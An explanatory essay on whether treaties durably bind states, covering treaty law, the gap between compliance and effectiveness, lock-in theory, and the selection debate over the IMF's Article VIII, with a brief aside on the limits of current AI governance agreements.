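# Whether treaty membership durably binds states to their commitments

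## What it means for a treaty to bind a state

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. States use treaties to settle borders, cut tariffs, limit weapons and set up organisations such as the European Union. Joining is voluntary, but once a state has joined, the obligations belong to the state rather than to the government that signed, so they pass to later governments. Some governments join for this reason, to make promises that their successors will find hard to break. Lawyers and political scientists have long disagreed about whether, and how often, treaties have this effect.

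The rules about treaties are set out in a treaty, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which had 119 parties by May 2026. The United States is not one of them, but it accepts parts of the convention as customary law, meaning rules that states follow out of legal duty whether or not they have signed a treaty.

### Joining and leaving

A document is a treaty if the parties meant it to create legal rights and duties, though their intent can be hard to establish afterwards. The title is little help. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, a convention, a charter, a protocol and an agreement can all be treaties. Negotiators often choose the word "declaration" because they want to announce aspirations without taking on duties, as they did with the Rio Declaration of 1992, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China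 on Hong Kong is a treaty.

Once negotiators have agreed on a text, their states sign it. Signature alone may bind two countries to a routine agreement, but more important treaties normally require a further step. For these, signature expresses only a willingness to proceed, though it does create a limited duty. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

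After signing a treaty, a state accepts it as legally binding by ratifying it. The time between signature and ratification allows the government to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that took no part in the original signing can accede instead, which has the same legal effect as ratification. "Accession" can also mean joining an existing organisation, such as the European Union.

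Even then the treaty may bind nobody, because it must first enter into force. Most large treaties set a threshold for this, usually a number of ratifications, and some also require ratification by particular kinds of state. If a treaty sets no threshold, every negotiating state has to consent. The Vienna Convention needed 35 states and took more than ten years to reach that number. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties to which international organisations are parties, also needs 35 states but has 34 after forty years, so it is still not in force.

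A state can also limit what it accepts by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters certain provisions as they apply to that state. Two parties to the same treaty may therefore have different obligations. A treaty can forbid reservations, and a state may not make one that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Enforcing this compatibility rule is largely up to the other parties. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state that raises no objection within twelve months counts as having accepted the reservation.

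Withdrawal means leaving a treaty lawfully. If the treaty has an exit clause, the state must follow it and remains bound until the withdrawal takes effect. If there is no exit clause, under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a state is presumed to have no right to leave, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A state that withdraws under either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

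### Legal force and practical force

The central rule is Article 26, known as *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept). A treaty in force is "binding upon the parties to it", and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party may not use its domestic law to justify failing to perform. So a new government that repeals the law implementing a treaty changes what its own courts will apply, but does not change the state's obligation to the other parties.

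An election is not a ground for ending a treaty. Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances, comes closest to giving a state a way out when its situation changes. It applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A government that simply regrets its predecessor's agreement does not meet these conditions.

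When a state commits a material breach, roughly a violation of something essential to the treaty, Article 60 mainly gives the injured parties permission to stop keeping their own side. If there are two parties, the injured one may suspend or terminate the treaty. If there are more, the others may do so by unanimous agreement, and a party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. This is a serious threat in a trade agreement, where the violator wants access to the other parties' markets, but a weak one in an agreement to keep a shared river clean, where parties that polluted the river in reply would hurt themselves.

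Courts have a limited role in holding states to treaties. Under the Vienna Convention's procedure, one party alone can take a dispute about ending a treaty to the International Court of Justice only if the dispute concerns a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may not contract out of it. Other such disputes go to conciliation. Some treaties provide stronger procedures for settling disputes, but states have to agree to those too.

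Raustiala (2000) points out in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* that a domestic majority can legitimately impose rules on a minority and enforce them, whereas treaty rules come from explicit bargains among sovereign equals. A treaty can therefore be binding in two senses. It has legal force if the duty exists, and practical force if the state acts differently because of that duty. A debtor in a town without courts still owes the money, but whether he pays may depend on how soon he will need to borrow again.

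Gustafsson (2018), in *Compliance and Membership Value in International Economic Law*, explains practical force in much this way. He argues that states keep international economic rules because they benefit from doing so, and he calls these benefits "membership value". Some of the value comes from achieving the agreement's aims, such as more trade. The rest comes from cooperation itself, which brings a good reputation, easier coordination, a say in decisions and international standing. The account is plausible for economic law, where states deal with each other constantly and have a lot to lose. It gives less reason to expect compliance where a single breach could bring a decisive gain.

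### Compliance, treaty effect and durability

People who ask whether a treaty "works" may be asking whether the state complies, meaning that its behaviour conforms to the rules, whether the treaty caused that behaviour, or whether the behaviour would survive a change of government or of interests. The answers to these questions can differ completely, as an invented case shows.

Two countries, Arda and Belmar, fish the same lake and ratify a treaty that caps each country's catch at 10,000 tonnes a year. Arda complies by landing 8,000 tonnes, but fuel is expensive and its fleet is small, so it would have landed 8,000 without the treaty. Some years later fuel becomes cheap, a new government wins office with the fishing towns' votes, and Arda's catch rises to 13,000 tonnes. Belmar breaches the treaty every year by landing 11,000 tonnes, but without the treaty it would land 16,000. Three governments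 later, both figures are unchanged.

| | Arda | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Does it comply? | Yes, until fuel gets cheap | No |
| Did the treaty change its catch? | No | Yes, by 5,000 tonnes a year |
| Did its restraint last? | No | Yes |

An inspector who looked only at compliance in the early years would praise Arda and criticize Belmar, even though Belmar accounts for all the fish the treaty saved.

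Arda has real counterparts. Raustiala notes that for most of their history, the international whaling agreements set total quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch. Recorded compliance was nearly perfect, and the quotas changed almost nothing. Even the record was doubtful, because evidence emerged later that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data and may have gone far over its quotas. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states met many of their environmental obligations in full because their economies had collapsed and pollution had fallen with output. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, measures emissions cuts against 1990 levels. Meyer notes in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* that this baseline let Russia count the huge reductions that came with the collapse.

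Belmar's position has parallels in domestic law. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, yet the limit still seems to slow them down. In the late 1980s, Los Angeles exceeded the federal ozone standard on as many as 180 days a year, and the official estimate for 1999 was under sixty. The city was still out of compliance, but its air was much better. Raustiala grants that other causes may have contributed, but he thinks few people would deny that the Clean Air Act deserves some credit.

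Raustiala calls this second quantity "effectiveness", meaning the desired change in behaviour that a rule brings about, whether or not the change solves the underlying problem. The term "treaty effect" expresses the same idea as the difference between what a state does as a member and what it would have done outside the treaty. Only the first can be observed, so researchers have to estimate the second, either by reasoning about what would probably have happened or by finding a natural experiment, in which one place changes a rule while similar places do not. Raustiala's example is Montana, which for a time replaced its daytime speed limit with a duty to drive reasonably. Most residents drove much as before. The share of drivers above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent in the opening months, and most of these were visitors from other states. The old limit had therefore affected behaviour,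 but only for a small minority of drivers. Comparisons this clean are rare, and much rarer for states than for drivers.

This is why a high rate of compliance alone is poor evidence that a treaty binds states. The legal scholar Louis Henkin wrote, in defence of international law, that almost all nations keep almost all of their international obligations almost all of the time. Raustiala replies that this would be just as true if states only ever promised what they were already doing. States choose which treaties to write and which to join, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, argue that this selection undermines the policy lessons others had drawn from good compliance records. The political scientist Lisa Martin goes further. In an essay that Duck of Minerva's *Are you for or against compliance?* (2013) discusses with approval,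 she concludes that compliance is the wrong thing to measure when studying what international law causes. That seems right about causes, but compliance still matters to the other parties, who care whether the cap holds this year and may not much mind why.

Whether a treaty durably binds a state can only be judged over time. Raustiala warned in 2000 against judging a treaty by compliance at a single moment, using the post-Soviet states as an example. He expected their economies to recover, and he expected the states to stop complying when that happened unless they also changed how they produced things. This was a forecast, but the same reasoning applies to any commitment that has not yet been tested.

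The cap could still have been useful even though it had no effect on Arda in the years of expensive fuel. If Arda had stopped at 10,000 tonnes when fuel became cheap, instead of going on to 13,000, the treaty would have reduced its catch by 3,000 tonnes a year just when it wanted to fish more. A government that hopes to tie its successors wants this kind of effect, which appears only when the people in office would rather not comply. Such moments may be few, or may not have come yet. A long record of full compliance is therefore consistent with a strong treaty, but also with one that nobody has had a reason to break.

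### Backsliding and the commitment problem

Backsliding means going back on a commitment or reform. A state backslides when it restores a tariff it had abolished, or takes back control of a central bank it had made independent. In democratic backsliding, an elected government erodes democratic institutions, for instance by filling the courts with loyalists or tilting the election rules so that voters can no longer easily remove it.

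A commitment problem arises earlier, when the promise is made. Suppose someone asks for a loan and sincerely means to repay it. Both sides can see that once he has spent the money, he will have nothing to gain by repaying it. The lender refuses because he may no longer be willing to repay when the loan is due, and both lose a deal that would have suited them. The problem is worse for governments, because the person who must keep a promise may not be the person who made it. A minister can offer a foreign company low taxes for twenty years, but the company knows that it cannot move its factory once it has built one, and that a later minister could take advantage of this to raise its taxes.

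Borrowers make their promises more credible by putting up collateral. The hope behind lock-in is that a treaty can do the same for a state by making a policy harder for later governments to reverse.

An agreement to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, would depend heavily on such a hope, because a state that held back would gain little if its rivals resumed development after an election, during a crisis or because of a technical advance. The arrangements governments had made by mid-November 2026 were much looser. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes a ten-country declaration on securing AI supply chains, which China had not joined, and an arrangement for the United States and China to report serious AI incidents to each other, which was not yet operating.

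## How membership could tie a government's hands

A government can bind its successors without a treaty by writing a policy into the constitution or handing decisions to an independent court or central bank. Moravcsik argued in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000) that governments also use international bodies for this purpose. The studies that have since tested this idea respond to his article.

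Joining a body that can rule against a government takes away some of its ministers' freedom to act, which Moravcsik calls the sovereignty cost. But ministers also know that they will lose office one day, perhaps to people who want to undo their work, and they may not trust themselves either. France and Italy, whose currencies were weak, pushed for closer exchange-rate cooperation in Europe, often in the hope that an outside commitment would steady their own economic policy. A government in this position joins a body that will make its policy harder to reverse for whoever is in power later. Investors, voters and other states then have more reason to trust the policy, because they can see that the government gave up some freedom to join and that reversal is now harder.

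Giving up the freedom to change a policy is worthwhile only if there is a serious risk that the policy will be reversed. A government that expects its policy to survive anyway gives up the same freedom for little benefit.

### Who wanted a strong human rights court

Moravcsik tested this reasoning on the European Convention on Human Rights. Members of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, negotiated the convention in 1949 and 1950. Unlike most treaties, it gives people a way to bring cases against their own government. The negotiators had to decide whether all members must accept the jurisdiction of a new court and whether all must allow individuals to complain. Moravcsik counts a government as supporting a binding system only if it wanted both rules to be compulsory.

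Support for both rules came mainly from new democracies. Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy and West Germany, which had been continuously democratic only since some date between 1920 and 1950, all wanted both. Of the seven countries that had been democracies since before 1920, only Belgium agreed, and only late. Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden opposed at least one of the rules, and Luxembourg opposed or abstained. Greece and Turkey, neither yet a stable democracy, also sided with the opponents. If powerful democracies had been pressing human rights on weaker states, or idealists in the freest countries had been persuading everyone else, we would expect Britain and Scandinavia to have led the way.

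The new democracies had recent reasons to worry. Hitler and Mussolini had both come to power constitutionally, and the Communist Party had more electoral support than any other party in France. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, the convention's main French advocate, asked whether fascism would have triumphed in Italy if the murder of Matteotti, a socialist politician, had gone before an international court.

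British officials believed that their law already met the convention in all but a few trivial respects, so joining would have required little of them. But they saw no benefit to Britain, and small objections were enough to put them off. A ministerial brief warned of lawsuits from "Communists, crooks, and cranks of every type", and the Lord Chancellor complained that judges would no longer be able to jail litigants who threw eggs at them. The French, by contrast, were afraid that communists would win an election. The negotiators eventually made both rules optional, so a government could ratify the convention without accepting the court.

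Moravcsik's theory explains this pattern better than the obvious alternatives do, since colonial powers took both sides of the argument, as did countries that Germany had invaded. But the evidence comes from one negotiation among fifteen governments, and the only confidential papers he draws on are Britain's. For the continental governments, he relies mostly on what their representatives said in debate, where they had reason to present themselves as defenders of democracy. He also concedes that his theory cannot be the main explanation for what happened afterwards, because European governments accepted more and more supervision even as they grew more confident that their democracies would last.

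Moravcsik expects governments to use treaties in this way when they fear what later governments will do, when the other members' views are close to their own, and when membership gives people at home a reason to keep the policy. The policy need not be liberal. In his account, the communist governments of Eastern Europe supported the Warsaw Pact because they feared for their legitimacy at home.

### Tying hands and sending signals

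Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can make a promise more believable. They can "tie their hands" by arranging to suffer later if they do not follow through, or "sink costs" by spending resources at the outset, for instance by mobilising troops. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies the distinction to international bodies and notes that earlier scholars had often confused commitment with signalling.

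A builder who promises to finish a house by June could sign a contract that takes £500 off his fee for every day he is late, which costs him nothing if he finishes on time. He could instead spend £5,000 of his own money on plans before work begins, which he would be less likely to do if he did not mean to finish. Only the contract gives him a reason to hurry when June comes, because the £5,000 is gone whether he finishes or not.

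Joining an international organisation can impose burdens at entry and penalties for later backsliding. A candidate may have to rewrite its criminal law before it is admitted, while a member may lose market access if it reverses its reforms. Meeting the entry conditions reveals something about the government that met them, but nothing about the opposition party that voted against joining, and the burden is already in the past by the time that party takes office. To restrain a successor, membership has to make reversal difficult or damaging when the successor is considering it. Entry conditions help with this only if they leave behind something that is hard to undo, such as a working court or factories that investors built because they trusted the reform.

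In human rights, a treaty's power to bind a government is closely connected to its value as a signal of that government's intentions, according to Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse (2013) in *Human Rights Institutions, Sovereignty Costs and Democratization*. If a treaty has no means of enforcement, a government that intends to go on torturing people can join as easily as one that intends to stop, so outsiders learn very little from a government's decision to join. Quek's experiments in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* support this for most kinds of signal. All four kinds he tested could make a promise more credible when the costs were high, but he reports this effect at low cost for only one.

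### What a violator could lose

Other members may penalize a violator, for instance by suspending it or retaliating against its exports. The African, Caribbean and Pacific Group of States reserves the right to suspend members that violate human rights. Such threats are most believable when the breach hurts the countries that would have to act. A government that jails its critics does little direct harm to its neighbours, and Moravcsik notes that governments almost never bring human rights cases against each other, although most human rights treaties allow it.

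A violator may also lose the benefits of membership. Mexico won few economic concessions from the United States and Canada when it joined the North American Free Trade Agreement, and many analysts concluded that its government was mainly trying to make its own market reforms credible. A later Mexican government that wanted to bring back trade barriers would have risked its access to the American market.

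Reputation can restrain a government even if nobody imposes a penalty. Membership can reassure foreign companies and other governments, and they may be warier of a state that has broken its promise. Reputation restrains a party less if it campaigned against the treaty, because few people will be surprised when it breaks the promise, and some of its voters will be pleased.

The remaining pressures to comply come from within the country. Most negotiators of the European Convention on Human Rights expected domestic politics to be the main means of enforcement, with international rulings prompting courts, parliaments and voters to act. British officials disliked the idea because they expected the same. They had little fear of foreign intervention but worried about how groups inside Britain might use the convention. Half a century later, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could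 not exclude gay people from its armed forces, and the British government immediately announced that it would comply.

This domestic channel is weak against the successors whom new democracies fear most. Those successors would take over the courts and silence the press, which are supposed to respond when a government breaks its treaty commitments.

### A simple model

A small model shows how these costs combine. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. A government keeps its word if

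g ≤ p(s + δm/(1−δ)) + a

where:

- g is the one-time gain from breaking the promise;
- p is the chance that others detect the breach and respond;
- s is the immediate penalty;
- m is the benefit, including the benefit of a good reputation, that the violator loses in every later period;
- δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the government puts on the next period compared with the present one;
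- a is the cost at home, from courts, voters or protests.

Losing m in the next period counts as a loss of δm today, losing it in the period after that counts as δ²m, and so on. If the loss is permanent, these amounts add up to δm/(1−δ).

Suppose that g = 10, s = 2, m = 1, δ = 0.9 and a = 3. The lost benefits add up to 9, so a government that breaks its promise loses 11 if others respond, plus 3 at home whether or not they do. If the chance of a response is only one half, its expected loss is 0.5 × 11 + 3 = 8.5. That is less than the gain of 10, so the government breaks its promise.

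| | p | δ | Expected cost of breach | Does the promise hold when g = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others respond half the time | 0.5 | 0.9 | 8.5 | No |
| Others usually respond | 0.8 | 0.9 | 11.8 | Yes |
| Others usually respond, but the government is short-sighted | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5.4 | No |

When δ is 0.9, the promise holds if p is above about 0.64. Patience matters a great deal because most of what the violator can lose lies in the future. At p = 0.8, the promise fails if δ drops below about 0.87. A government that expects to lose the next election may well be this short-sighted, since its successor would bear the loss of benefits.

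If the government gained 20 instead of 10 by breaking its promise, better inspection would not stop it, because its expected loss would be at most 14 even if detection and response were certain.

Forgiveness also weakens the promise. The calculation assumes that the violator never gets its benefits back. If the other members restore them after three periods, the lost benefits shrink from 9 to about 2.4, and even with p at 0.8 the expected loss falls from 11.8 to about 6.6. The other members often want the violator back because they lose trade or cooperation too, and a government planning a breach can anticipate this.

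In the model, the treaty's effect can also be narrow. Suppose a government would lose 3 at home by reversing the policy, with or without the treaty. It would keep the policy anyway if it stood to gain less than 3 from reversal, as Arda did when fuel was expensive, and would reverse it despite the treaty if it stood to gain more than 11.8. Membership changes the outcome only for governments that stand to gain between 3 and 11.8.

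### The five binding conditions

The model suggests four conditions under which a commitment is likely to hold, and a fifth comes from something it leaves out.

1. The gain from breach is small beside what the violator can lose.
2. Others see the breach in time.
3. Someone can and will punish it.
4. Domestic groups or courts defend compliance.
5. Exit is slow or costly.

The condition about gains comes from comparing g with the losses. Detection and punishment are both part of p, but they are worth separating because a treaty can be good at one and bad at the other. If inspectors catch nine breaches in ten but the other members act on only slightly more than half of those, p is about 0.5 and the promise in the example fails. Timing also matters because some gains are hard to reverse. If a ruling comes three years after a rigged election, the winner is already in office and has spent those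 years appointing loyalists.

The domestic condition comes from a. If a new government takes control of its courts and press, reducing a from 3 to 0, the promise that held at 11.8 is worth only 8.8 and breaks. Domestic strength can also make up for weakness abroad. With p at 0.5, raising a from 3 to 5 makes the promise hold. Failing one condition therefore does not always break the promise, although a large enough gain will outweigh all the other conditions.

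The formula leaves out exit because it lets a government only comply or breach. A real government can often leave lawfully, and the penalties for breach then hardly matter. A government that leaves is certain to lose the benefits of membership, but it escapes the penalty for breach and may face little penalty at home because it has broken no law. In the example, a government that faces no penalty at home loses 9 by leaving. Because it gains 10, it would withdraw, even though it would not breach at a loss of 11.8.

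A notice period helps hold a state to a treaty by giving other states time to respond before the obligation ends, which can shrink the gain from leaving. It also gives opponents at home time to organise, and an election may come before the notice runs out. In 1950, British ministers foresaw that a later government might come under pressure to accept the human rights court, so they tried to include a clause letting any state leave the convention on six months' notice.

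### Which states choose to be bound

If governments join international bodies to lock in their policies, those that fear reversal should be the most eager to join, and they should prefer bodies with real power. Researchers can check this by looking at which governments joined which bodies and when, but that doesn't show whether joining prevented any reversals.

Simmons's *Why Commit?* reports the least encouraging results for the lock-in theory. She studied the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that entered into force in 1976. She scored each country each year, starting from 0 if it had done nothing and rising as it signed, ratified and accepted optional extras such as letting individuals complain to a UN committee. Old democracies committed themselves more deeply than unstable ones, the opposite of what the lock-in theory predicts. The estimated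 effect of having been a democracy since the First World War was nearly four times that of being an unstable democracy. Neither how much a country's democracy score had swung over the years nor how much it had recently improved had a clear effect.

Simmons then ran her main test on five more UN treaties, covering economic and social rights, racial discrimination, women, children and torture. Only the torture convention fitted the theory, and only by a small margin. Neighbouring countries' behaviour predicted commitment better, as did having a left-wing government in most cases. Countries with a legal system inherited from Britain tended to commit less. She suggests that this also explains British resistance in 1950, because judges in a common-law system make much of the law case by case, and a list of rights from outside fits badly with that. This may be part of the explanation, but the Dutch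 and the Scandinavians resisted without having such a system, and Ireland had one and was in favour. Simmons accepts Moravcsik's account of the European negotiations and doubts only that it applies more widely.

Most UN human rights treaties have little power over their members, so they are unlikely to lock governments into their commitments. Hafner-Burton and colleagues therefore compared weak bodies with strong ones. They collected 57 international organisations and 36 treaties that dealt with human rights between 1945 and 2000, and scored each from 0 to 10 on features such as regular reporting, a role for campaign groups, and the power to expel a violator or rule against it. The League of Arab States scored 2, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe scored 8.

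Countries that had moved towards democracy in the previous five years were no more likely than others to join human rights bodies in general, but the bodies they joined had roughly double the sovereignty costs. When Hafner-Burton and colleagues analysed organisations and treaties separately, the increase was over 70 per cent for organisations and about 30 per cent for treaties. The result held when they excluded members of the European Union, and when they controlled for wealth, foreign aid and past treatment of citizens.

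This is consistent with lock-in, but also with other motives. Hafner-Burton and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot directly observe whether a government was tying its hands, sending a signal or responding to an inducement. Inducement is a serious possibility because the European Union virtually requires candidates to join several human rights bodies before they can join the Union. A government might accept a strict court because it fears what its successors will do, or because it wants EU subsidies.

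*Why Governments Cede Sovereignty*, a study of regional human rights courts, criticises how both sets of supporting evidence measure delegation, the transfer of real authority to an international body. Hafner-Burton and colleagues count NATO as a human rights organisation, alongside actual courts, and give all ten features in their index the same weight. Moravcsik recorded what governments argued for in 1950, which is not always what they later accepted. The European court's jurisdiction was optional until 1998, so the dates of acceptance are known. Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg, all old democracies, had accepted it by 1958, and Britain did so in 1966. Italy waited until 1973 and France until 1974. These dates are a problem for the theory, because a French government that wanted protection against a communist election victory needed the court in the 1950s.

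The study tests the theory by examining when 41 European countries, from 1950 to 1998, and 29 countries in the Americas, from 1969 to 2004, accepted their regional courts. If the theory is right, countries in the middle of the democracy scale should be the most likely to accept, and acceptance should tend to follow gains in democracy.

The evidence from the Americas fit both predictions. Many countries accepted the Inter-American Court of Human Rights almost immediately after becoming democratic, while the United States, Canada, Jamaica and the Bahamas stayed out. These holdouts also have British legal roots, as Simmons would expect. The analysis allows for this, but with so few countries the two explanations are hard to separate. In Europe, countries in the middle of the democracy scale were again more likely to accept, but only slightly, because so many old democracies had accepted too.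 The link between acceptance and recent gains in democracy was unclear. Most European transitions came in the 1990s, just as the Council of Europe was moving to make the court compulsory, so it is hard to tell whether the transition or the Council's move led the new democracies to accept.

The same study repeated the analysis for the UN covenant that Simmons had examined and, like her, found no convincing sign of lock-in. Poland, Romania and the Soviet Union all ratified the covenant as dictatorships, but the Eastern bloc countries accepted the European court only after they had become much more democratic. The studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Governments that want to bind themselves seem, at least in the Americas, to look for bodies that can bind them, while dictatorships are willing to sign treaties that lack that power.

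## Whether treaties change behaviour or attract states that would comply anyway

If the states that join a treaty already differ from those that stay out, the two groups will probably keep behaving differently afterwards, even if the treaty has no effect. Researchers call this the selection effect, and it can make an ineffective treaty look very successful.

Suppose that 100 coastal countries can join a treaty against dumping rubbish at sea. Sixty have plenty of landfill space, and 90 per cent of those never dump, whether or not they are members. The other forty are short of space, and only 20 per cent of those never dump. The treaty changes no country's behaviour. Fifty of the countries with plenty of space join, because they do not have to change anything to comply. Ten of the countries that are short of space also join.

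| | Countries | Countries that refrain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members with landfill space | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Members without | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All members | 60 | 47 | 78% |
| Non-members with landfill space | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Non-members without | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| All non-members | 40 | 15 | 38% |

Members refrain about twice as often as non-members. The gap disappears when a researcher with data on landfill space compares members and non-members that have similar amounts. But if the gap comes from something nobody has measured, such as how much ministers care about clean beaches, the researcher cannot remove it this way.

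Now suppose the treaty does change the behaviour of the ten members without space, so that half of them refrain instead of a fifth. The members' overall rate rises only from 78 to 83 per cent. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell the useful treaty from the useless one.

Selection can also hide a treaty's effect. If unstable democracies are the most eager to join strong human rights courts, as the lock-in theory predicts, members may have worse records than non-members even where the court improves their behaviour.

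### Management or enforcement

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes made the optimistic case for treaties in the early 1990s and in their book *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They held that states generally comply with regulatory treaties, although penalties are rare. States that fall short usually do so because the treaty is ambiguous, the government lacks the capacity to carry it out, or social and economic conditions have changed beyond its control. Punishment is expensive and fixes none of these problems. Only major powers can impose sanctions on their own, and they usually do so against weak countries.

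Chayes and Chayes therefore wanted the parties to treat a lapse as a shared problem. They recommended better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing. In their view, openness deters cheating even without sanctions, because a state that expects to be found out expects to gain less from cheating.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom call this the "managerial" school. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* they accept that compliance is high but compare the managerialists' reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to cut music budgets. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse much less, and fifteen in a district without cuts. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that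 her own orchestras have switched to easier music.

States tend to choose treaties they can keep, so Downs and his co-authors consider a treaty's "depth of cooperation", the extent to which it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth is distinct from the treaty effect, which is how much the treaty actually changes states' behaviour.

They illustrate the link between depth and enforcement with a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. Both would gain from cutting tariffs together, but each would gain even more by cheating while the other complied. If one cheats, the other punishes it by going back to high tariffs. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent, but the deepest cut that can hold, about 37 per cent, needs the threat of permanent punishment. The exact figures depend on the numbers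 used in the model, but deeper cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement.

If this is right, deep agreements that hold without enforcement should be rare. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom found few. The second SALT treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Countries made most of the early cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals before they had ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required those cuts. In trade and European integration, by contrast, enforcement became stronger as the rules became much more demanding.

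They also doubt that most breaches are accidents. European subsidies to oilseed producers and American limits on sugar imports broke trade rules but pleased domestic lobbies, so technical assistance probably would not have prevented them.

Downs and his co-authors admit that their argument undermines the managerial case without proving that deep cooperation depends on enforcement. States may accept strong enforcement in trade and in Europe because they already expect to comply, so enforcement could accompany deep cooperation without causing it. The large arms cuts agreed around 1990 are also hard for the theory to explain, because the agreements were deep but had no enforcement provisions. Downs and his co-authors reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody knows how many weapons it would have built without the agreements. That is reasonable, but it means that one of the few hard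 tests of the theory is inconclusive.

### The IMF's Article VIII

The best-known attempt to separate the effect of a treaty from the selection of states that join it concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding treaty. Members that choose to accept the article's obligations promise not to restrict current payments, such as an importer's purchase of dollars to pay a foreign supplier. Governments are tempted to impose such restrictions when foreign currency runs short.

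A country cannot formally withdraw its acceptance of Article VIII, and the IMF offers no direct reward for accepting and no punishment for refusing. If acceptance changes behaviour, it therefore probably does so through reputation, as Simmons argued in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000). A government that accepts raises investors' expectations and will lose credibility if it then disappoints them.

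Simmons's data covered up to 133 IMF members each year from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted Article VIII imposed payment restrictions in 26 per cent of the yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for the others. This 50-point gap shrank when Simmons controlled for economic conditions such as growth, currency reserves and the use of IMF loans, but countries that had accepted were still up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

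von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. She pointed out that the Fund itself does much of the selecting. Its staff first press a country to remove its restrictions and usually urge it to accept Article VIII only afterwards. Its official policy is that members should first satisfy themselves that they are unlikely to need restrictions again.

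The timing fits this account. Among countries that eventually accepted, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent over roughly the last four years before acceptance. Once von Stein controlled for economic conditions, countries in those four years behaved no differently from countries that had already accepted. Even long before acceptance, the eventual accepters restricted payments less than countries that never accepted.

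To estimate what remained, von Stein built a statistical model with three equations. One predicts whether a country accepts Article VIII. The other two predict whether a country will restrict payments, one for countries that have accepted and one for countries that have not. The model also estimates whether the errors in these predictions are correlated. If countries that accept sooner than their economies would suggest also restrict less than their economies would suggest, something unmeasured probably explains both, such as a real belief in open markets.

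For countries that had accepted, the errors were clearly correlated (−0.53). For the others, the correlation was −0.34, which could have been chance. Von Stein then estimated how an average country that had not accepted would behave if it had. Acceptance made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country lifted them, but made almost no difference after that. She attributed between 31 and 95 per cent of the conventional estimate to selection.

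She concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen. Governments have to do so much before accepting it that countries with no intention of complying rarely get that far. Investors can learn something from a country's acceptance, but its government has already done the difficult part by then.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain states. A burdensome promise should attract mainly governments that mean to keep it, but even a sincere government will sometimes face an unforeseen currency shortage, and the promise gives it a reason to try harder to avoid restrictions. They also argued that the treaty may itself cause good behaviour before acceptance, since a government planning to make a promise has reason to make sure it can keep it.

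von Stein had anticipated this last point. If countries behaved well in order to build a reputation under the treaty, she argued, they would hardly relax afterwards, yet they were more likely to restrict payments in later years than in the year they accepted. Nor would preparation explain why future members behaved differently long before they accepted. These are good reasons to think that preparation is not the whole explanation, but it could still be part of it.

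The statistical half of the reply is stronger. Simmons and Hopkins reran von Stein's model without its correction for selection, leaving everything else unchanged. For countries that had restricted payments in the previous year, the estimated effect was 13.7 points without the correction and 9.8 with it; for countries one year further on, it was 16.4 and 12.9. The correction therefore accounted for only about four points, and most of the difference from the 2000 estimate came from other choices, especially how the model allowed for the time since a country's last restriction. Simmons and Hopkins also found that one variable marked every year after acceptance and so predicted acceptance perfectly. This flaw meant that the estimates would not approach the correct values even with unlimited data.

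This defence also raises a problem for the original study, because Simmons's own method, when it uses von Stein's treatment of time, gives an effect of about 12 points for countries one year past their last restriction, less than half the effect she had published.

Simmons and Hopkins therefore tried matching, which pairs each member with a similar non-member. They studied 66 countries that had accepted Article VIII, each over six years, from four years before acceptance to one year after. They searched 1,634 six-year periods in which a country had not accepted for those with the same record of restrictions over the first four years and a similar estimated chance of accepting. They also accounted for membership of the world trade system, openness to foreign investment and democracy, as observable signs of the political will that von Stein had treated as unobservable.

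| Method | How much less likely countries were to restrict payments after accepting |
|---|---|
| Raw comparison | 50 points |
| Regression with controls, 2000 | Up to 27 points |
| Selection model, 2005 | 13 points in the first year after lifting restrictions, then almost none |
| Matching, 2005 | 18 points in the year of acceptance, 24 points in the year after |

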